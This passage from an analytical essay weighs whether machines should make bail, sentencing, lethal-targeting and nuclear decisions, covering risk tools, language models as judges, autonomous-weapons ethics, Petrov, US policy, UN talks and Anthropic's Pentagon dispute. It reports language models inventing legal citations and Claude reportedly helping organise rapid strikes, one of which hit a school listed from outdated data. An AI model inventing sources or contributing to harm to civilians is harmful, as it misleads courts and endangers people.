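Eric Loomis complained that his risk score described a group and not him, an objection that falls under Huq's third heading. Huq replies that a machine can take in a great deal about one person and that human judges generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research on bail in Britain, which found that judges relied on a few cues and considered them in a fixed order. In one such experiment, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule that used only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

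Huq does find a subtler form of the complaint, which he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are probably true, but only the friend's would be different if the screen were another colour. If courts convicted people on evidence like the owner's, that evidence would be the same whether or not they had broken the law, so the threat of punishment would not deter anyone.

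That is a serious objection to statistical findings of guilt. Huq thinks it doesn't apply to predictions, such as whether a defendant will come back for trial, and he adds that deterrence is the state's interest and not the defendant's. The second point seems wrong, because anyone who obeys the law has a strong personal interest in living under a system where obeying it keeps them out of prison.

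Huq considers the demand that the state give reasons for its actions. He replies that officials often give none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that people build reasons into a machine when they design it.

Huq's last heading covers effects beyond the individual case. Automation makes state power easier to use, it favours organizations that hold large amounts of data, and it may stop judges from developing the law one case at a time. Huq takes these worries seriously but thinks an individual right is the wrong remedy, because people who decide separately whether to insist on a human can't restrain a government. He prefers audits, or measures that break up concentrations of power. His reply works against a right to opt out of automated decisions, but it hardly applies to a law that bars machines from a kind of decision altogether.

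### A right to a better decision

Huq would still keep machines away from decisions that involve ethical judgment or for which there is no good measure of the thing to predict. That would leave most sentencing to people, so in practice he is closer to the defenders of fixed limits than his argument suggests. But he excludes machines because the technology cannot do the job, so his limit could change if the technology improved. He was writing in 2020 about systems that find statistical patterns in records. Language models can now produce moral and legal arguments, and if experts came to find those arguments as good as a judge's, his reason for excluding machines would become much weaker.

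Where machines are suitable, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly. The system must also avoid flawed training data, meet the usual standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Under this right, Catherine Taylor could demand a sound system but not a human review of her file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of risk tools report calibration, so even the statistical part of the right would be hard to enforce at present.

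In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese suggests that calls for a human decision may eventually give way to calls for a right to a machine decision, at least where machines decide better. Some people already wait years for an official to decide their case. He also points to eBay, where customers who have used the automated dispute system are more likely to return than those who have never had a dispute. That is weak evidence about courts, because eBay's customers chose to use the site and usually risk only the price of a purchase.

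Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that where AI outperforms people, individuals should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to use it. She adds that the law should sometimes even forbid human intervention. She thinks legislators apply a double standard, because they study AI's failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare people and machines on results, availability to large numbers of people, ease of explanation, ease of tracing failures, capacity to improve, and liability.

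None of the six criteria measures whether a defendant receives the kind of respect that Susienka thinks only a person can give. Even if a machine did better on all six, the comparison would have left out the principled objections. Lobel could reply that people who want respect included should say how many more mistakes they would accept to preserve it, and few of them have.

Lobel's best example is aviation. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is engaged, so pilots give up the controls in some of the riskier conditions. This shows that people can accept automation when lives depend on it. But the standard for holding an altitude is very clear, and the pilot doesn't have to decide what matters. Lobel is less convincing when she says the evidence shows that tools like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall. Dyevre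 and Shahvaroughi found that risk tools have had modest effects at most on real decisions, and that good studies of their effects on different racial groups are scarce.

A right to demand a machine would let each defendant choose between a machine and a judge, but a duty to use one would take that choice away. A defendant's choice of a judge can also affect other people, because a mistaken release can lead to a crime against someone who had no say in the choice.

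### Formulas, judges and bail

All of these proposals depend on machines making fewer mistakes than people. Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas well before computers were common. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl predicted that formulas would do better than experts who weighed the evidence informally. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

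In the review by Grove and colleagues, experts' experience made no difference to how they compared with formulas, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. This is a problem for defenders of human judgment, because an interview is where an expert might notice remorse or fear that isn't in the file. A plausible explanation is that people are good at noticing such things but bad at deciding how much they should count. If so, a court might do best to have people gather the evidence and use a formula to combine it.

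In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a more advanced program against judges who set bail in New York City. Bail suits this kind of test because the judge mainly has to predict how the defendant will behave before trial. But researchers can see only how released defendants behaved, not how jailed ones would have behaved. Released defendants with the same charges and history are an unreliable guide to the jailed ones, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the records.

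The researchers got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The defendants whom lenient judges released showed how similar defendants jailed by strict judges might have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

In their simulation, the program could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in crime. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious.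 A program trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual policy more consistently.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the argument from accuracy, but "crime" in the study mostly meant failing to appear in court, and other studies have had different results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine factors, made more mistakes than judges and was needlessly harsh. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts very little.

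The program in the New York simulation outperformed the judges, but a legislature needs to know how well the system it would actually use performs, and whether giving judges the machine's advice and leaving the decision to them would bring the same benefit. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, advice from the Public Safety Assessment did not significantly change how often judges were wrong. The advice may have had little to add, since the same tool had done worse than judges when researchers compared them directly, although Lobel might see the result as proof that people waste good advice.

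Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the bail study, writes that judges also differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and that a single judge is inconsistent from day to day. Football results may explain a little of that day-to-day inconsistency. Huq's main example is federal sentencing in the United States, where judges had to follow guidelines until the Supreme Court made them optional in 2005. He regards the guidelines as a very simple algorithm, to which the ruling added human discretion. Differences between judges then grew sharply. One study found that they had doubled, and that a defendant could get six months more just because the case had gone to a harsh judge. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

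### Language models as judges

A bail program predicts one outcome from a short list of facts. Language models can also read arguments and apply the law, so researchers have begun testing them on cases that judges decided in earlier experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an experiment with 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model's rulings depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy. *Judge AI* (2026), which reports on the same line of experiments, concludes that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges had.

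*Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared GPT-5 with judges on the same technical question about jurisdiction. The law supplied either a fixed rule or a looser standard, depending on which court heard the case. Some judges departed from the law under both, while GPT-5 made no mistakes under either.

These results depend on what counts as a mistake. The researchers counted every departure from the law as an error, although *Silicon Formalism* accepts that a judge who applies a standard may be using the discretion it allows. A judge who departs from precedent out of sympathy may be biased, but may also have noticed that the precedent fits the case badly. This scoring would mark Aristotle's equitable judge as wrong for sparing the man with the iron ring, and a machine as correct for punishing the man for using an iron weapon.

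The experiments also supplied the model with the legal materials it needed. Models are less reliable when they have to find the law themselves, and the same kind of system that can apply a supplied precedent perfectly can also invent one. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate at which ChatGPT models invented legal citations did not fall consistently over eight generations, and GPT-5.1 did it more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI-invented material, including some judges' own orders, and 1,264 of these matters are from 2026 alone. The increase must partly reflect wider use of these tools.

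Models did much worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which tested them on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal board. They averaged 72% on factual correctness but less than 40% on legal reasoning, and the examiners warned that the models' fluent style could mislead inexperienced lawyers. Newer models would probably score higher. The study also had a language model grade the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners'. If that persists, courts will find it hard to use one model to check another.

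### What an error rate can hide

Some of the invented example's assumptions favor the machine. Suppose that 8% of the 10,000 defendants would flee or commit a crime if a court released them. A program that released everyone, without predicting anything, would then make 800 mistakes, fewer than the judges made.

Researchers therefore often use another measure, the probability that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools scored from 0.64 to 0.73, so even the highest-scoring tool would put more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

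The machine's mistakes might also fall mainly on one group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 defendants belong to a minority, that judges are wrong about 12% of every group, and that half of the machine's 800 mistakes concern the minority:

| Invented example | Mistakes by judges | Mistakes by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 minority defendants | 240 (12%) | 400 (20%) |
| 8,000 other defendants | 960 (12%) | 400 (5%) |
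| All 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) | 800 (8%) |

The machine still makes 400 fewer mistakes, but minority defendants now have good reason to support the ban. Some people would no longer choose the machine, even before knowing whose case will go wrong.

Huq treats this as a problem of equality, to be solved separately from accuracy, and says that going back to human judges could produce the same uneven pattern with more mistakes. That could happen, but in this example going back would help the minority. Improving the machine would be better still, if possible. Even then, there is more than one kind of fairness. If one group reoffends more often than another, an imperfect tool generally cannot make "high risk" equally reliable for both groups and also make people who would not reoffend equally likely to get that label in each. Somebody has to choose between these on grounds other than the overall error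 rate.

Mistakes that repeat are another problem. Suppose that three judges hear each case and decide by majority, and that each is wrong 12% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.12² × 0.88 + 0.12³ ≈ 0.04

So the panel makes about 400 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and the machine makes 800. Adding two more copies of the machine wouldn't reduce that number, because all three would give the same answers. Real judges share many prejudices, so a real panel would make more mistakes than this one, and it would cost three times as much. But a defendant whom one judge has misunderstood can at least hope that an appeal court will see the case differently, whereas if every court used the same machine, the appeal would repeat the mistake.

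A single fault in an automated system can do enormous damage. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, mentions an Australian system that sent half a million flawed debt notices to people who had received social security. But a fault in one system may be easier to find and correct than the separate bad habits of thousands of officials. Langford wonders whether this happened in Ontario, where software made 1,132 errors about who was eligible for benefits but later audits don't seem to report the same problem. He recommends minimising danger whether it comes from people or machines.

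Researchers may also be checking decisions against unreliable records. Many studies of risk tools count a person as having reoffended only if the police arrest them again or a court convicts them. Some reoffenders are never caught, and the number who are depends partly on how many police officers patrol their neighbourhood. Suppose that the machine's 8% error rate and the judges' 12% were calculated from official records, and that those records are wrong about 500 of the 10,000 people. The machine could then have made anywhere from 300 to 1,300 mistakes, and the judges from 700 to 1,700. If the machine has learned to reproduce the errors in the records, and the judges have avoided some of them, the judges could be more accurate. Missed court dates are a better measure, because they don't depend on how closely the police watch an area.

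A criminal sentence has no such record to compare it with, and neither does an exam grade, Moor's example of a fuzzy standard. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner says he suspects AI will be "more consistent and therefore fair". Consistency matters. If two judges choosing between prison and probation disagreed about 20% of cases, at least one of them would be wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates would average at least 10%, even if nobody knew the right answers. But a machine could give the same answer to the same file every time and still be wrong.

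The calculation also assumes that every case has one right answer. If three years and four years are both reasonable sentences for the same crime, two judges can disagree without either making a mistake. The defendant who gets four years can still complain that the difference was luck. A machine would remove that luck, but so would binding guidelines like those American federal judges had to follow before 2005. Huq, though, would say these guidelines were already a kind of machine.

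## Decisions to kill

Unlike a prison sentence, a killing cannot be corrected on appeal. The argument from accuracy is therefore especially strong in war, where each mistake a machine avoided could save a civilian's life. Yet many people who would let a program set bail would never let one choose whom to shoot. Armies also have to decide what part emotion should play, because fear, anger and pity all affect whom soldiers kill.

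An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has switched it on. A drone whose pilot picks each target on a screen isn't autonomous in this sense, even if it flies itself.

### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because he could die if he waits. A robot could wait until the driver's intentions were clear, since the army would lose only a machine. Nor would it be motivated by revenge for a dead comrade. Arkin also expected it to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the American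 warship USS Vincennes, expecting an attack, mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for a fighter diving towards them, and killed all 290 people on board.

Arkin took his evidence about soldiers from an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that a US Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as those with low levels to say they had mistreated noncombatants.

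Most of these figures describe attitudes, and the 10% includes damage to property as well as physical violence. The link with anger is only a correlation. Troops who had seen more fighting probably had more to be angry about and also met more civilians in dangerous situations. But people rarely exaggerate their own misconduct in an army survey, so the true rates may well be higher. Soldiers' conduct can also improve. Warner and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 that soldiers in one American brigade in Iraq admitted to less misconduct after training in battlefield ethics, though the study had no control group.

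Machines without fear or anger still make mistakes. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. Its crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Arkin knew he had no battlefield record of ethical robots to compare with the survey. He supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could do better than soldiers, so the limit he proposed was contingent on their performance.

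Arkin did build a prototype of the part that would enforce the law, which he called an ethical governor. It checks each proposed attack against a list of constraints. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and its orders require it. The governor then looks for the weapon and position that would do the least harm to civilians. One test case came from Afghanistan in 2006, when a drone photographed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The rules of engagement forbade attacks on cemeteries, so the governor blocked the strike, as American officers had.

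Arkin also gave his design a version of guilt. If an attack does more harm than the robot predicted, a number representing guilt goes up, and as it passes successive thresholds the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. He wanted robots without anger, but he evidently thought they should have something that served the same purpose as remorse.

### Pity and reluctance

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic took the opposite view of emotion in *Losing Humanity* (2012). They argued that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians, so using a weapon without compassion would remove one of civilians' protections.

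The most famous evidence for such restraint is poor. After the Second World War, the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of American riflemen in combat had fired their weapons. The psychologist and former soldier Dave Grossman later used this as evidence of a natural resistance to killing. But in 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected the statistics. Robert Engen, who studied wartime questionnaires from Canadian infantry officers, found little evidence of the problem, and some officers complained that their men fired too much. Even if Marshall had been right, the riflemen may have held back from fear of drawing fire rather than from pity.

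Individual cases are better documented. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described in an essay how an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along it in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature, and "you don't feel like shooting at him."

The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot. A robot that followed them perfectly, with orders to attack enemy soldiers, would have killed the man. So a robot could obey the law better than soldiers do and still kill more people. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully and sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, and Arkin's robot would do neither. Whether that would save lives depends on how often soldiers do each. Armies investigate at least some unlawful killings, but nobody counts the people soldiers decide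 not to shoot.

The My Lai massacre provides evidence for both sides. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Their company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps, so Arkin could cite the massacre as an example of what anger does. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some villagers who were trying to escape, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. Arkin's governor, if it worked, would have stopped a machine from shooting the villagers, but the machine would not have landed to protect them unless someone had thought to program it to.

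Soldiers' reluctance to kill also limits what governments can do to their own people. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. But this protection is unreliable. Two years earlier, enough Chinese troops had obeyed orders for the government to clear the protesters around Tiananmen Square. A ruler with an army of robots would not have to worry about refusals. Better performance doesn't answer this objection, since a more dependable weapon would be more useful to such a ruler. A software governor that blocked unlawful orders would help only if the ruler could not remove it.

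### Dignity and the duty not to delegate

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, conceded much to Arkin. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he wrote that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or spite, and that they do not rape. But he asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if such machines saved lives overall. If so, he argued, no level of technical competence could justify their use. This position is stricter than the right-reasons argument, whose defenders accepted that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection.

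Heyns's reason was that machines lack "morality and mortality". He thought that a human being should make each decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. If a machine decides, nobody has a chance to reconsider. In a later paper he added that a person targeted by an algorithm has nobody to appeal to for mercy.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people have a duty not to give machines the authority to start using lethal force. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and in Asaro's view a killing is arbitrary unless whoever decides on it recognises the target as a human being, understands what taking a life means, and considers whether the reasons are good enough. He argues that a machine can't do this, so human beings should determine whether force is legitimate "in each and every case". He compares this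 with a criminal trial, in which somebody must consider the case as well as follow the correct procedure.

A common reply is that being blown apart by a shell is no more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz raised this doubt in *The Ethics and Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016). Soldiers have long died from bombs, shells and machine guns whose users never saw their faces. And a killer who looks his victim in the eye and deliberates carefully can still treat him with contempt, as many perpetrators of massacres have.

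Heyns and Asaro can answer that the indignity lies in how someone became a target and has little to do with how he dies. The gunner who shells a barracks doesn't know the men inside, but somebody decided to attack that barracks at that time. This answer works for a shell aimed at a particular building, less well for a barrage across a whole valley, and not at all for a landmine, which may kill someone years after the people who laid it have gone home. Heyns accepted this about landmines, and gave the absence of human judgment as one reason so many countries had banned them. But Asaro's "each and every case" standard would then condemn much of what armies already do with ordinary weapons. If he relaxes it so that one decision can cover a barrage, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack tanks in an empty desert for one hour also seems to have decided enough.

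A commander who knows that everything tank-shaped in a stretch of desert is an enemy tank can weigh whether to kill before launching the weapon. In a city, the weapon would have to decide whether a man carrying a pipe is a fighter or a civilian, and nobody could have weighed that in advance. The argument from dignity is therefore stronger against machines that pick out individual people than against autonomous weapons in general.

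### Sparrow's missing culprit

Robert Sparrow, whose argument about machines and moral dilemmas came later, based his case on responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible for this war crime, and eliminates the candidates:

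1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't answer for these. If they told the army that the weapon might sometimes choose the wrong target, the army accepted that risk. And the more the weapon learns for itself, the less its choices reflect theirs.
3. The commanding officer can't answer for them either. Officers do take responsibility for shells that miss, but a shell doesn't choose its target. If the weapon really makes its own choices, it is unfair to blame the officer for them.
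4. Nor can the machine. Holding someone responsible means being able to punish them, and nothing counts as punishing a thing that can't suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such a weapon is wrong.

The third step is the most doubtful. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes bombs prisoners and launches it anyway is reckless, and can fairly take the blame. Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon that is reliable enough for a careful officer to use but unpredictable enough to do something nobody foresaw. Such weapons may well exist, but a bombing by one of them looks more like an accident.

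Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller developed this reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), which compares autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers don't promise that a bridge can't fall. Society decides how much risk to tolerate, and if a bridge meets that standard and still fails, its builders may have done nothing wrong. Autonomous weapons would have a standard too, and if one falls short of it, whoever built, approved or misused the weapon is to blame. Sparrow could object that a bridge doesn't aim at anyone, while his aircraft picked out the surrendering men and attacked them. That does seem worse than a bridge collapsing. But the feeling that there must be a culprit may come from imagining the aircraft as a kind of person, and according to step four it isn't one.

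Sparrow's argument, like other arguments from a responsibility gap, also loses force as wrongful killings become rarer. And human armies often fail to hold people responsible for such killings. After My Lai a court convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who was confined for about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest. Sparrow can reasonably answer that the army could have punished more people and chose not to, whereas with the aircraft there would be nobody to punish.

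### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

People who want to keep humans in charge of lethal decisions often mention the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where a computer processed signals from satellites that watched American missile bases. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest level of reliability. Relations with the United States were terrible because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what was happening, and he told them it was a false alarm.

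He later explained his decision to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* (1999) and to the BBC (2013). Several of his reasons were ordinary inferences. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't trust it. The alert had passed nearly 30 checks so smoothly that he found it suspicious, and the satellite radar operators told him they had seen no missiles, although he had instructions to rely on the computer. But he also told Hoffman, "I had a funny feeling in my gut", and he put the odds that the alert was real at about 50-50. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

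A simple calculation shows why doubting the computer was reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

So about 99 alarms in 100 would be false, even with a good system. If the tension that autumn had raised the nightly chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the chance that an alarm was real would be close to 50%, roughly the odds that Petrov gave. A program could do this calculation, but somebody would have to tell it how likely an attack was. Neither superpower had ever launched a nuclear attack on the other, so there was no record from which to estimate that chance.

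The incident proves that a warning system can report a false attack with high confidence and that a person can catch the mistake. Petrov had good reasons as well as a feeling, and nobody can now separate their effects, so we can't conclude that the feeling was what caught it. A programmer could have written a rule that treated any attack by only a few missiles as doubtful, but nobody had, and under the official procedure Petrov was supposed to trust the readout. That supports keeping someone who can notice what the designers failed to expect, whether or not noticing takes emotion.

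We can also infer little from one success about how often people get such decisions right. The crew of the Vincennes had a strong impression too, and it was wrong. To judge a policy of trusting officers' instincts, we would need to know how often officers would dismiss a real attack, but there has never been one. Petrov may not even have prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched missiles on a satellite warning alone.

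According to Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders, but they rejected it. The system they built, Perimeter, left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

### Nuclear launch

The United States and China took a joint position on that final step in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This one-sentence political statement includes no way to check whether either country keeps to it, and it covers only the decision itself. Petrov's job was to decide what to report to his superiors, and a country could automate that job without violating the statement's wording. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human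 "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out.

Congress has considered making part of this law. The Senate's draft of the 2026 defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the bill's AI provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". This limit is principled, but it is unusually easy to accept for nuclear launch, because the decision is so rare that reserving it for people barely reduces efficiency, and because no amount of testing could show that a machine made it well.

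### Autonomous weapons in American policy

American policy on conventional weapons is more permissive than its reputation suggests. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them.

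Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming attack, where a person could not approve every interception quickly enough. The directive also does not cover mines, the weapons whose victims get the least human attention. Its tests mostly concern whether a weapon works reliably and lawfully, so the limit could change as weapons improve. Arkin would have little trouble with a limit of that kind, but Asaro would reject it.

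A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be the military's practice, but the directive doesn't require it. A person in the loop may also not deliberate much. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Early in that war the United States hit a girls' school that it had listed as a military site, reportedly because its data were out of date. If officers approved targets at that speed from the same faulty list, they were much like the judge who always follows the score.

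The directive's wording may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defence department 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, to bring its drone programmes together (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Yearly reviews can help the directive keep up with the technology, but a rule that can change every year can hardly serve as a fixed boundary.

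### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It would allow others under limits on their targets, area and duration of use. This fits the difference between the desert and the city quite well, since a machine could still attack tanks but would not be allowed to target a man with a pipe. Better engineering could make some weapons predictable enough to escape the first ban, but the ban on targeting people would apply to even the most accurate machine.

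During the convention's review conference in November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged governments to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but their proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

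Most countries supported work towards a treaty, so the failure doesn't show that the case for a ban is weak. But many of those countries have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, so the case isn't necessarily strong either. Campaigners cited by ABC News say drones that can choose and hit targets by themselves have already appeared in a few conflicts.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments negotiated, Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. It let the US military use Claude but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In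 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two prohibitions. It said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). More reliable AI would remove only the stated objection to weapons, so on that issue Anthropic and Hegseth disagreed less about whether a machine may ever kill than about who should judge when it is ready. The company knows its model's weaknesses better than any general does, but voters can't remove its executives. Soldiers who depend on a system also need to know that its maker's restrictions won't stop it working mid-operation.

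That last worry persuaded the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It cited the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. A month earlier, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The June memorandum had already extended Hegseth's position to other companies. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI firms that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Anthropic petitioned against the Washington ruling on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s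 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case.

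## Whether unease about machine decisions counts as evidence

Many people who have never heard of Asaro's argument or the responsibility gap still feel, before they can say why, that a machine should not choose whom to kill. Weizenbaum trusted such feelings enough to call some uses of computers disgusting, and his critics replied that disgust was not an argument. If the feeling is a response to something wrong, it could justify a limit while philosophers are still looking for the reasons. If it is only discomfort with something new, lawmakers who relied on it would give up better decisions without good reason.

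### Jason's surgery

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of Americans' and Canadians' views on machines making decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. In most of the studies, participants rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for a person or a machine to decide. For parole decisions, the average rating was 3.42 for a state committee and 1.80 for a computer.

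People might have given these answers because they expected the computer to decide badly, so later studies included the outcome of the decision. In one story, a boy hit by a car will probably be paralysed for life. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. Participants rated the doctor higher than the computer both when the boy died (2.81 versus 1.91) and when he recovered (3.43 versus 2.71).

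One good result is weak evidence of how well a machine usually decides, because a poor decision-maker can be lucky. Another study therefore gave participants success rates. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants wanted the computer to decide. The share was 72% when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

Other participants read about only the doctor or only the computer, and for them the success rate made no significant difference. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is stubborn. But the higher rate didn't help the doctor either, so these participants may not have known how to judge the number without seeing the other option.

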